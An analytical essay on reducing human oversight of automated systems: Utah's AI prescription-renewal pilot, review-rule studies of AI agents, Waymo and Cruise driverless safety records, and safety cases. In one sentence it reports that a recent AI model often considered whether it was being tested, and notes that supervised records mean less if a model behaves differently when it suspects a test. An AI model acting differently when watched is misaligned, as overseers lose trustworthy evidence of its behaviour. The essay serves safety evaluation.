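Miles driven per takeover is a popular measure of progress in self-driving cars because it is easy to calculate. But the number of takeovers depends on the safety drivers as well as the car. For example, two companies might each test a fleet for 100,000 miles. The first tells its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They do so 100 times and prevent five collisions. The second tells its drivers to let the software try to handle a problem first. They take over 20 times and prevent ten collisions, but one more happens anyway. The second fleet looks five times better when measured by miles per takeover, but without safety drivers it would have had 11 collisions, compared with five for the first fleet.

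A falling takeover count within one fleet is also ambiguous. The software may have improved, the company may have moved to easier streets, or the drivers may have come to trust the car and stopped watching closely. In the last case, the count falls because supervision has got worse. A company that expects outsiders to judge it by the count also has a reason to discourage takeovers, which makes testing more dangerous. It is more useful to count the takeovers found necessary on replay plus the collisions that drivers failed to prevent, broken down by road type and conditions.

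### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has published a plan to remove doctors in stages from decisions about renewing prescriptions. The state can exempt companies from some of its rules while they test AI products. In October 2025 it signed an exemption agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The software checks a network of prescription records and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either approves the renewal or sends the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

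The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out three phases. All parties signed the agreement, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

| Phase | Patients | Physicians' review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, technical success |
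| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The agreement sets no passing score for any of these benchmarks, and several, such as speed and technical success, don't measure safety. Doctronic must also report any harm to patients that it learns of, and the state can end the pilot at any time for any reason. But the agreement doesn't specify a level of agreement or harm that would prevent the move to the next phase.

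Other pilots in the state have numerical thresholds. Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the office's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Newer pilots, in which software also recommends treatment, must reach at least 95% agreement and miss no "hard stops", the conditions that require the software to block a case or hand it over.

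Doctronic's signed agreement called for doctors to review the first 250 prescriptions across all drugs combined, and for phase two to check every renewal. Some press accounts gave different terms. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the 250 applied to each class of medication, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that phase two would check 10% of cases. The state has since changed the 250-prescription rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

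### What 250 cases can rule out

By the rule of three, 250 cases without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 1.2%. The software has escalated 28% of requests, so under the original plan, 250 patients with one request each would produce about 180 approvals. Even without a failure, those would exclude only rates above about 1.7%. The list had 191 drugs, so 250 patients would average fewer than two per drug. Since a few drugs account for many prescriptions, some drugs would probably not have come up at all.

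The amended rule is clearly better because it applies the 1.2% bound to each group instead of to all the drugs at once. But the drugs within a group still differ widely. The original list puts atorvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, in the same cardiovascular class as chlorthalidone, a diuretic for which the state's advisers want a recent blood test on file. If the new groups follow those classes, the cardiovascular group could advance after 250 prescriptions, hardly any of them for chlorthalidone. Counting prescriptions also gives slightly weaker evidence than counting patients, because one person may renew several drugs and give the same wrong or incomplete answers each time.

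A pass mark would not solve the problem of small samples. Legion can pass with four disagreements in 250 requests, a result consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests would be consistent with a rate of up to about 1.6%.

### What the agreement rate means

The first five months of data, published in May 2026, came from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, reviewers wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The software escalated the remaining 28%. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the other 31% were overcautious.

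If physicians would have renewed the prescriptions in the overcautious cases, they would have renewed about 74% of all requests, so a program that approved everything would have matched their judgement about 74% of the time. Doctronic's software matched it about 85% of the time, so it was doing some useful sorting, though less than one might infer from the 91% figure alone.

The state also reports that either the first or a second physician found 97% of recommended renewals appropriate. The second physician saw only the disputed cases, so the second review could raise the figure from 91% but not lower it. If second physicians had also read the undisputed cases, they would probably have questioned some of them. The remaining 3%, where both physicians had doubts, is more informative. If the first reviewers' objections had been random, second physicians would have shared about 9% of them. They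 shared about a third, so at least some of the objections probably reflected a real problem with the case or with what the software had asked.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is sensible because no machine can match every doctor when doctors differ. But the same rate of disagreement can lead to different amounts of harm. Two doctors might disagree in 9% of cases over whether to wait for a routine test, while a machine might disagree with them in 9% of cases because it overlooks dangerous interactions. Doctronic therefore had to rate the risk in each disagreement. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, at about three months, the ratings ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, and neither the company nor the public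 had reported a serious safety incident.

Risk ratings can't reveal errors that the software and the reviewer share. Reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate using the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a pregnancy, or the patient didn't mention failing kidneys, the physician might approve the mistake, and the record would show agreement. As with any supervised record, the absence of serious incidents doesn't show how the software would perform alone, because a physician had authorised every prescription.

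Doctors' own disagreement also makes Legion's 98% pass mark harder to interpret. If two independent doctors agree on about 91% of renewals, the software can't reach 98% agreement with both. If its agreement with reviewers is well above the rate between doctors, the reviewers may be deferring to it. Doctors may agree more often about Legion's drugs, but the state should measure that before it treats 98% as evidence of safety. Some reviewers could decide each case from the patient's full record before seeing the software's recommendation.

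### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April it recommended suspending it immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without this reassessment may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every refill, and that the software would have to show consistent safety in each phase before the next could begin. The physician's review is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't justify starting phase two, because the safety described in the response came from the software and the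 physician together.

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had already criticised the limited pre-launch evidence and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone, in which its software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. The article also pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Comparing renewal decisions one by one would not detect the loss of those visits.

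The state has since started an outside evaluation and arranged for a third party to validate Doctronic's data. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The dispute is partly over what to compare the software with. The board compares it with a careful physician who reassesses the patient, while the office compares it with ordinary practice. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a full health record may reveal a new diagnosis, a worrying blood test or a drug that another doctor has stopped, and that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it recommends encouraging patients to share their records, not requiring it. Pharmacists in Utah can already give emergency refills based on what they have dispensed before, and covering doctors often renew prescriptions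 with little individual review. By one estimate, 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so without the software some patients may go without the drug.

The office's comparison is fair about access, but it doesn't establish the software's failure rate. The memorandum concludes that safety in a real-world population "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because nobody knows how the people who choose to use the service differ from other patients. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its initial term ran to October 2026, and continuing it would require a new decision by the office.

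### Withdrawing review in stages

Utah's sequence is sound. In phase one the software commits to a recommendation before the physician acts, so its errors can be measured while patients are still protected. Phase two tests whether anything changes when prescriptions go out unreviewed. The physician can still limit the damage afterwards, but how much depends on the drug. Taking an unsuitable antihistamine for three days will probably do a patient little harm, but a patient who has started to bleed on a blood thinner may need treatment sooner than that. For three drugs that prevent clots, the memorandum proposes questions about bleeding before every refill, a first supply of only 30 days and a visit to a physician at about 90 days. Using different schedules for different drugs makes more sense than moving all of them on the same date.

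Phase three can detect a large deterioration but not a small one. Suppose the software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are mistakes. A 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. If a faulty update raised the number of mistakes to 60, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one, although the reviewer would still have to recognise it. For a drug with 20 renewals a month, a 5% sample contains one prescription on average. Reviewers should therefore sample a larger share of the rarer and riskier drugs, and of all renewals in the weeks after an update.

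An update can also return some approvals to an earlier phase. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that reviewers thought it had escalated needlessly. Approving all of them would raise the approval rate from 72% to about 81% of requests, and the additional approvals would come from the cases that were hardest for the software. The 250 reviews of the earlier version would include no such approvals. Doctronic could run the new version on saved conversations, but if the new version asks patients different questions, the saved answers won't show how patients would have responded. For a period, the new approvals need review before they are issued, even if the others have moved to a later phase.

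The operator also has to be able to restore human review. In the newer pilots that recommend treatment, a severe adverse event or critical system failure puts every case back under physicians' review, according to the office. That works only if the company can still call on enough physicians, so an operator with such a plan can't dismiss all its reviewers as soon as the software passes.

### How much review an AI agent needs

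Companies face the same decision with language-model agents that carry out office tasks in several steps. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 such agents on 750 audits of medical records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the record, applied the clinical standard and gave a verdict with its confidence. A rule then determined whether to accept the verdict or send it to a clinician. For each agent, the researchers chose the cheapest rule that met a reliability target, then tested it unchanged on cases they had not used to choose it.

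Two of the agents were almost equally accurate alone, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Over 10,000 audits, GPT-5.4 would need 960 more reviews despite being slightly more accurate. The number of reviews depends on how well the review rule picks out wrong answers. If an agent is less confident when it is wrong, the company can send its low-confidence cases to a person and accept most of the rest. Otherwise, people have to read many correct answers to find the errors.

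Likewise, for Doctronic, an overall agreement rate matters less than whether the dangerous requests are among the 28% escalated to a physician. READY's results also depend on assumptions about how well the reviewers perform. A target of 76% allows almost one audit in four to be wrong, which might be tolerable for a first pass through old records but not for a decision about treatment.

Even a large supervised record is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a recent model often considered whether it was being tested.

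## The record of fleets that already drive without a person

Nobody can directly measure how a system performs alone until its human supervisors have left. Driverless cars have the largest public record of this kind. Most of it comes from Waymo, whose cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers in the same cities. But they have also driven past stopped school buses and into closed motorway lanes, and these errors don't appear in the crash rate unless the car hits something.

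### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports that operators of automated cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. It counts crashes in which something touched the car, regardless of fault, but excludes those in which the car was legally parked. It then divides that count by its driverless miles to get a crash rate.

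Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not motorways. It counts vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes. A typical police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make a fleet that drove exactly like the humans around it look almost twice as dangerous. Waymo also weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

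The 32% under-reporting rate is a national estimate and may differ between cities, but the reduction in injury crashes is large even without this correction. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the human figure would be about 696 and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo doesn't correct for under-reporting of serious injuries or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are in those comparisons.

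### Crashes per mile

In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed study comparing crashes over 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with human crash rates. They found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected from human drivers, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers. Waymo had 2 claims for bodily injury where human drivers would have had about 26, a reduction of 92%, and 88% fewer claims for property damage. Compared with humans driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 90% and 86%. This partly answers Koopman and Widen's objection that automated cars get credit for safety features that a human-driven car could have too. Claims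 are also a useful check because the injured person, not Waymo, decides whether to make one.

In its newest figures, which cover all 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The serious-injury figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo puts that reduction at 94.8%, or 55 crashes, which implies about 58 crashes at the human rate and 3 for Waymo.

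The Poisson distribution is the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 0.62 serious crashes, it would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. If the average were 8.77, it would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval is therefore 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. Dividing by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

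Reclassifying a few cases wouldn't change the result much. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming it, and marks the others as unknown. If five more turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 86%. But a single crash can noticeably change a count this small. On 16 November a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and pushed it into a second one, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person had life-threatening injuries. Because Waymo counts each vehicle separately, that crash could add two to a total that stood at three in June.

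### Deaths, cities and conditions

It isn't yet clear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human-driven cars, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge. Its total is close to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths at all. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. The reporter Bigad Shaban described it as the first fatal collision in America to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

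Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026, without establishing that Waymo caused any of them. One of these, the Dallas crash described in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), came after the June cut-off. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the national rate that RAND used. The comparison is crude because the national rate includes motorways and country roads, but it suggests that this distance is too short to rule out a death rate well above the national one.

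Serious injuries are easier to compare, though not in every city. The counts below follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes at the human rate | Waymo's serious crashes | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 33 | 2 | 19% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 9.5 | 1 | 50% |
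| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | about 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | about 160% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 13% |

More than half of the expected crashes are in San Francisco, so the overall figure mostly describes that city. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record. Differences in milder outcomes can be detected sooner. Waymo (2026) reported that its reductions in airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta were already statistically significant after 5.4 million miles.

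People outside the car also benefit. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, 9 that injured cyclists instead of 65, and 8 that injured motorcyclists instead of 43. For pedestrians, the interval for the reduction is 84% to 97%. This is good evidence that robotaxis don't protect their passengers at the expense of everyone else.

The figures aren't broken down by age, and the pedestrian detectors tested earlier did worst on children. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. But the model starts from the speed Waymo's software had chosen, so it can't show whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the hour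 and the children nearby. NHTSA is investigating that question.

There are no data for some conditions. None of the five cities gets much snow, and Waymo leaves motorways out of the published comparison because it has driven few miles on them. Performance in new cities has to be inferred. If five randomly chosen cities all do better than human drivers, as many as 45% of cities could still do worse, and Waymo didn't choose its cities at random. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, thinks the consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions, and it does for cities with similar streets and weather.

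### Outside checks and the human baseline

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports by hand and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

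In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it came from only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate of about four crashes per million miles, human drivers would have roughly two crashes over that distance.

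The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, since Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. IIHS used regional mileage and included crashes without injuries, which people are less likely to report. Waymo weights its human crash rate towards dense districts, which raises that rate for the city. Both methods are defensible, but the size of the reduction in San Francisco evidently depends on which is used. Across all four cities, Waymo and IIHS agree closely on injury crashes, and IIHS found 81% fewer.

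Another objection is that driverless cars have fewer injury crashes partly because they often carry nobody. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. This is mostly convincing because crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82%. But a real part of the injury reduction still comes from having fewer people in the car, not from better driving.

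Critics also object to comparing Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the traffic that exists, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is fair, but the comparison is still with the average human driver, so the crash rates don't show whether the cars are safer without a safety driver than they were with one.

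Some remaining differences could favour either side. Waymo can stop service in bad weather, while the human rate includes people who drive through it. Waymo can't adjust for time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. Its figures also pool every software release, because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each, so a single bad release could go unnoticed in the total. Quartz notes calls for more independent evaluation, since much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo does publish its mileage and crash identifiers, so outsiders can repeat the calculation, but they depend on reports that Waymo writes. In 26 cases, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. When Jang used a language model to read the written accounts, its output matched that finding in only 7 of those cases.

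### What Tesla and other companies publish

IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. These companies' crash rates per mile are unknown because NHTSA doesn't require companies to disclose their mileage, and only Waymo volunteered its driverless miles.

Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin appeared by August to be running without supervision. Tesla publishes miles between collisions for customers who use its driving software, but those customers must supervise it, so the figure measures the software and a person together. In 2025 Tesla also asked NHTSA to withhold the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. Without those accounts, outsiders can see that a crash happened but not how it happened.

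Researchers can compare the kinds of crashes that companies have even without mileage data. Jang found that in rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about one eighth as often as they were struck, whereas human drivers do both equally often. The ratio was similar without the dominant operator, though much less certain. But this comparison doesn't measure how often a company's cars crash, because a company with ten times as many crashes could have the same mix.

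One company's safety record can't establish that another company's system is safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless service in San Francisco, when Waymo had driven about a million miles and Cruise about three quarters of a million. Cruise had more crashes per mile. Regulators deciding whether Tesla or Zoox is safe therefore need figures from that company.

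### Cruise in San Francisco

A system with a low average incident rate may still be unsafe in some conditions, and incidents can reveal them. A single error proves little, since people make errors too. An error that the system repeats whenever the same circumstances arise is much stronger evidence, because it identifies a condition in which the system can't be trusted.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to move out of the lane. A camera had recorded her legs, but the software didn't keep track of them. Exponent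 concluded that an attentive human would have known that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

The tests did not cover what the car does after a collision. Scenario tests usually end at the first contact because they are designed to show whether the car avoids it. Placing a mannequin under the front of a stationary car on a closed track would have exposed this fault, if someone had thought to test whether the car would stay still. Driving experience was unlikely to reveal it. Cruise estimated in its recall that a similar collision could occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance that it would have had such a collision by then was between 5% and 39%.

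California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after such impacts. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on while the arm was still out, because the software had classified them as blocking the bus. The release reached most of the fleet in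 mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October after an incident in Georgia. It reasoned that Waymo's fleet, which covered two million miles a week, had probably done the same thing before. Waymo sent a fix to every affected car between 5 and 17 November, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

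The Austin school district counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo's cars and asked the company to stop driving when children were boarding or leaving buses. According to The Robot Report, five of the violations came after Waymo had said that updates would solve the problem. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company refused to suspend service. Waymo's safety chief acknowledged that its behaviour should be better, but also cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. That average is true but almost irrelevant here, because it covers all pedestrians and none of these violations had injured anyone.

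The problem recurred after the fix. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. In the formula at the start, the assistant's answer counts as a wrong override. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, also reports that five human drivers passed the same bus.

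In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the transport researcher William Riggs said that Waymo was not entirely at fault in every case. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but its recall report doesn't give the rate, so it is unclear whether its cars did so more often than people.

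To catch this fault, Waymo needed to test whether its cars obeyed traffic law when a bus kept its stop arm out for a minute or more while other vehicles waited. A test scored only on collisions could not have caught it, because the cars didn't hit anyone. Waymo also needed to repeat the traffic-law test on each release, because the feature had caused no known trouble until an update to a different part of the software. The January case shows the need to test whether remote assistants answer such questions correctly, too.

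### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the lights were out, some of them blocking traffic, and the company suspended service.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm what the car had detected. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo had adopted the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. It said it would revise its emergency plans and give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

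A car tested alone would probably have done well, because it would have had an assistant's full attention. The missing test was of the fleet and its staff together, with hundreds of cars sending requests in the same few minutes. Koopman and Widen had warned in 2024 of such a power cut.

### Closed motorway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix, five of them on the same day, drove past ramp-closure signs into planned motorway construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted motorway driving again on 19 May and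 recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed motorway service on 25 June.

The first remedy dealt mainly with closures that Waymo could know about in advance, and did not prevent cars from misjudging a line of cones. Engineers could have used a closed stretch of motorway, with cones in several layouts and a second hazard nearby, to test the choice that the software got wrong. Before letting the cars back onto motorways, they could also have replayed the April events with the signs, cones and traffic rearranged.

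These 13 events happened on three days, so they are closer to three independent failures than to 13. Waymo's published safety comparison includes none of them because it excludes motorways. The new software slows the car when it may be in a construction zone, and Waymo has made more remote assistance available there. The extra assistance may be sensible, but it gives the remote staff another task, and many cars could need their help at once.

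### Remote assistance as a shared fallback

A safety driver serves one car, but a remote assistant can serve many as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, each request takes 30 seconds to answer, and 15 assistants are on duty. The assistants can answer 1,800 requests an hour, so they are busy 56% of the time and waits are short.

Then the lights go out, and each car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. The assistants still answer 1,800 questions an hour, so each car gets an answer about every 33 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and waits in the road for almost all the rest, so about 82% of the fleet is stopped at any moment. Doubling the number of assistants would reduce this only to about 64%.

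An operator should therefore test the whole system before removing safety drivers, and again whenever the fleet grows. It can replay a city-wide event at full scale and measure how long cars wait, where they stop, and what they do if nobody answers. It should repeat the test with the mobile network overloaded, since a power cut may cause both the event and the overload.

The assistants' accuracy needs a separate test. The operator can mix recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work, like the planted errors described earlier. If assistants correctly identify 300 active school buses in a row, the upper bound on their error rate is 1%. Because missing an active school bus is so dangerous, the operator could also program the car not to pass a bus on one assistant's word alone while its cameras still detect flashing lights.

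### One fault in every car

A bad human driver endangers the people near one car, but a bad software release puts the same fault into thousands of cars within days, and the number of failures grows with the fleet's mileage. A company can also repair every car within days, while nobody can correct a habit in all human drivers at once. Waymo's school-bus update, for example, reached the whole fleet in 12 days.

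Releasing an update to a few cars first keeps most of that advantage. Suppose a fault appears once in 500,000 miles, engineers recognise it after three cases, and a repair takes four weeks. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's now does, would reach the third case in under three days, then have about 32 more before the repair arrived. If only 5% of the cars had the update, the third case would come after about seven and a half weeks. The company could then return those cars to the old version, limiting the total to 3 failures instead of about 35.

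Trying an update on a small group of cars first delays the full release by several weeks, which matters if the update also prevents crashes. A small group is also likely to miss rare faults. Those cars would have driven 1.5 million miles, and a fault that appears once in 10 million miles would have an 86% chance of not showing up. Operators therefore still need to run scenario tests on every release and be able to withdraw it quickly.

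### Small steps that an operator can reverse

Testing with safety drivers could hardly have revealed these faults in full, because a safety driver would have kept the Cruise car stationary, held the brake beside the school bus, and driven through the dark junction without asking anyone. Replaying these interventions in simulation would have helped only if engineers had recognised them as important. The load on remote staff appears only once many cars run without drivers. Some evidence therefore comes only after human fallback is removed, which puts passengers and bystanders at risk. The operator controls that risk mainly by choosing how much fallback to remove at once.

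The rule of three gives a rough guide. After n driverless miles without a serious crash, a fleet whose true rate is at the upper bound would have, over the next m miles,

3 × m ÷ n

serious crashes on average. If the next stage only doubles the total distance, that is at most about three. If it increases the total tenfold, it is 27. A company that expands gradually therefore limits the damage even when its cars are as bad as the evidence allows. The formula applies only to roads and weather like those already driven. On a motorway or in snow, n starts again near zero, and the first stage should be correspondingly small.

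A step toward removing human fallback also has to be reversible. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road. The same day, the company barred its fleet from times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It did this before it had a permanent repair. Transport Topics reports that Waymo also suspended robotaxi operations in the affected city, and later resumed driving there before readmitting passengers. Waymo could pull back its cars quickly because it owns them all and controls where each one goes. A hospital that has dismissed its second readers, or a city whose residents have come to depend on robotaxis, can't go back as easily.

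The size of a first step should be set as a number of cars or miles, not as a share of the fleet. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars (Claims Journal). Testing new software in 5% of them would involve 1,000 cars, more than Cruise's entire recall.

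## How safety cases and approval rules weigh the evidence

Before a company removes the driver from any of its cars, someone has to decide whether the evidence from trials, simulations and supervised driving is sufficient. Companies increasingly explain that decision in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's method for writing one. California now requires a safety case before it grants a permit for driverless cars, and new UN rules will require one too.

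### A safety case for stopped school buses

Some legal requirements need little argument, such as a minimum following distance, which a car either meets or fails to meet in each test. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) contrasts these with general requirements, such as that a system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. No list of tests can show that a system meets that requirement, so the manufacturer has to argue that its test results also apply to situations it didn't test.

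The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "these cars are safe enough to drive in Austin with nobody at the wheel". The company divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. Part of the argument might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In Austin, a driverless car passes a school bus with its stop arm out in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters |
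| Argument | The car won't pass if it recognises the bus, waits until the arm folds away, and gets no wrong answer from a remote assistant |
| Evidence that it recognises the bus | 3,000 recorded encounters, by day and night, with no misses |
| Evidence that it waits | 3,000 simulated stops, some repeated on a track, with no early departures |
| Evidence that assistants answer correctly | 300 test questions mixed into normal work, with no errors. Cars ask in 5% of encounters |
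| Known gap | No tests with a broken stop arm or with low sun behind the bus |

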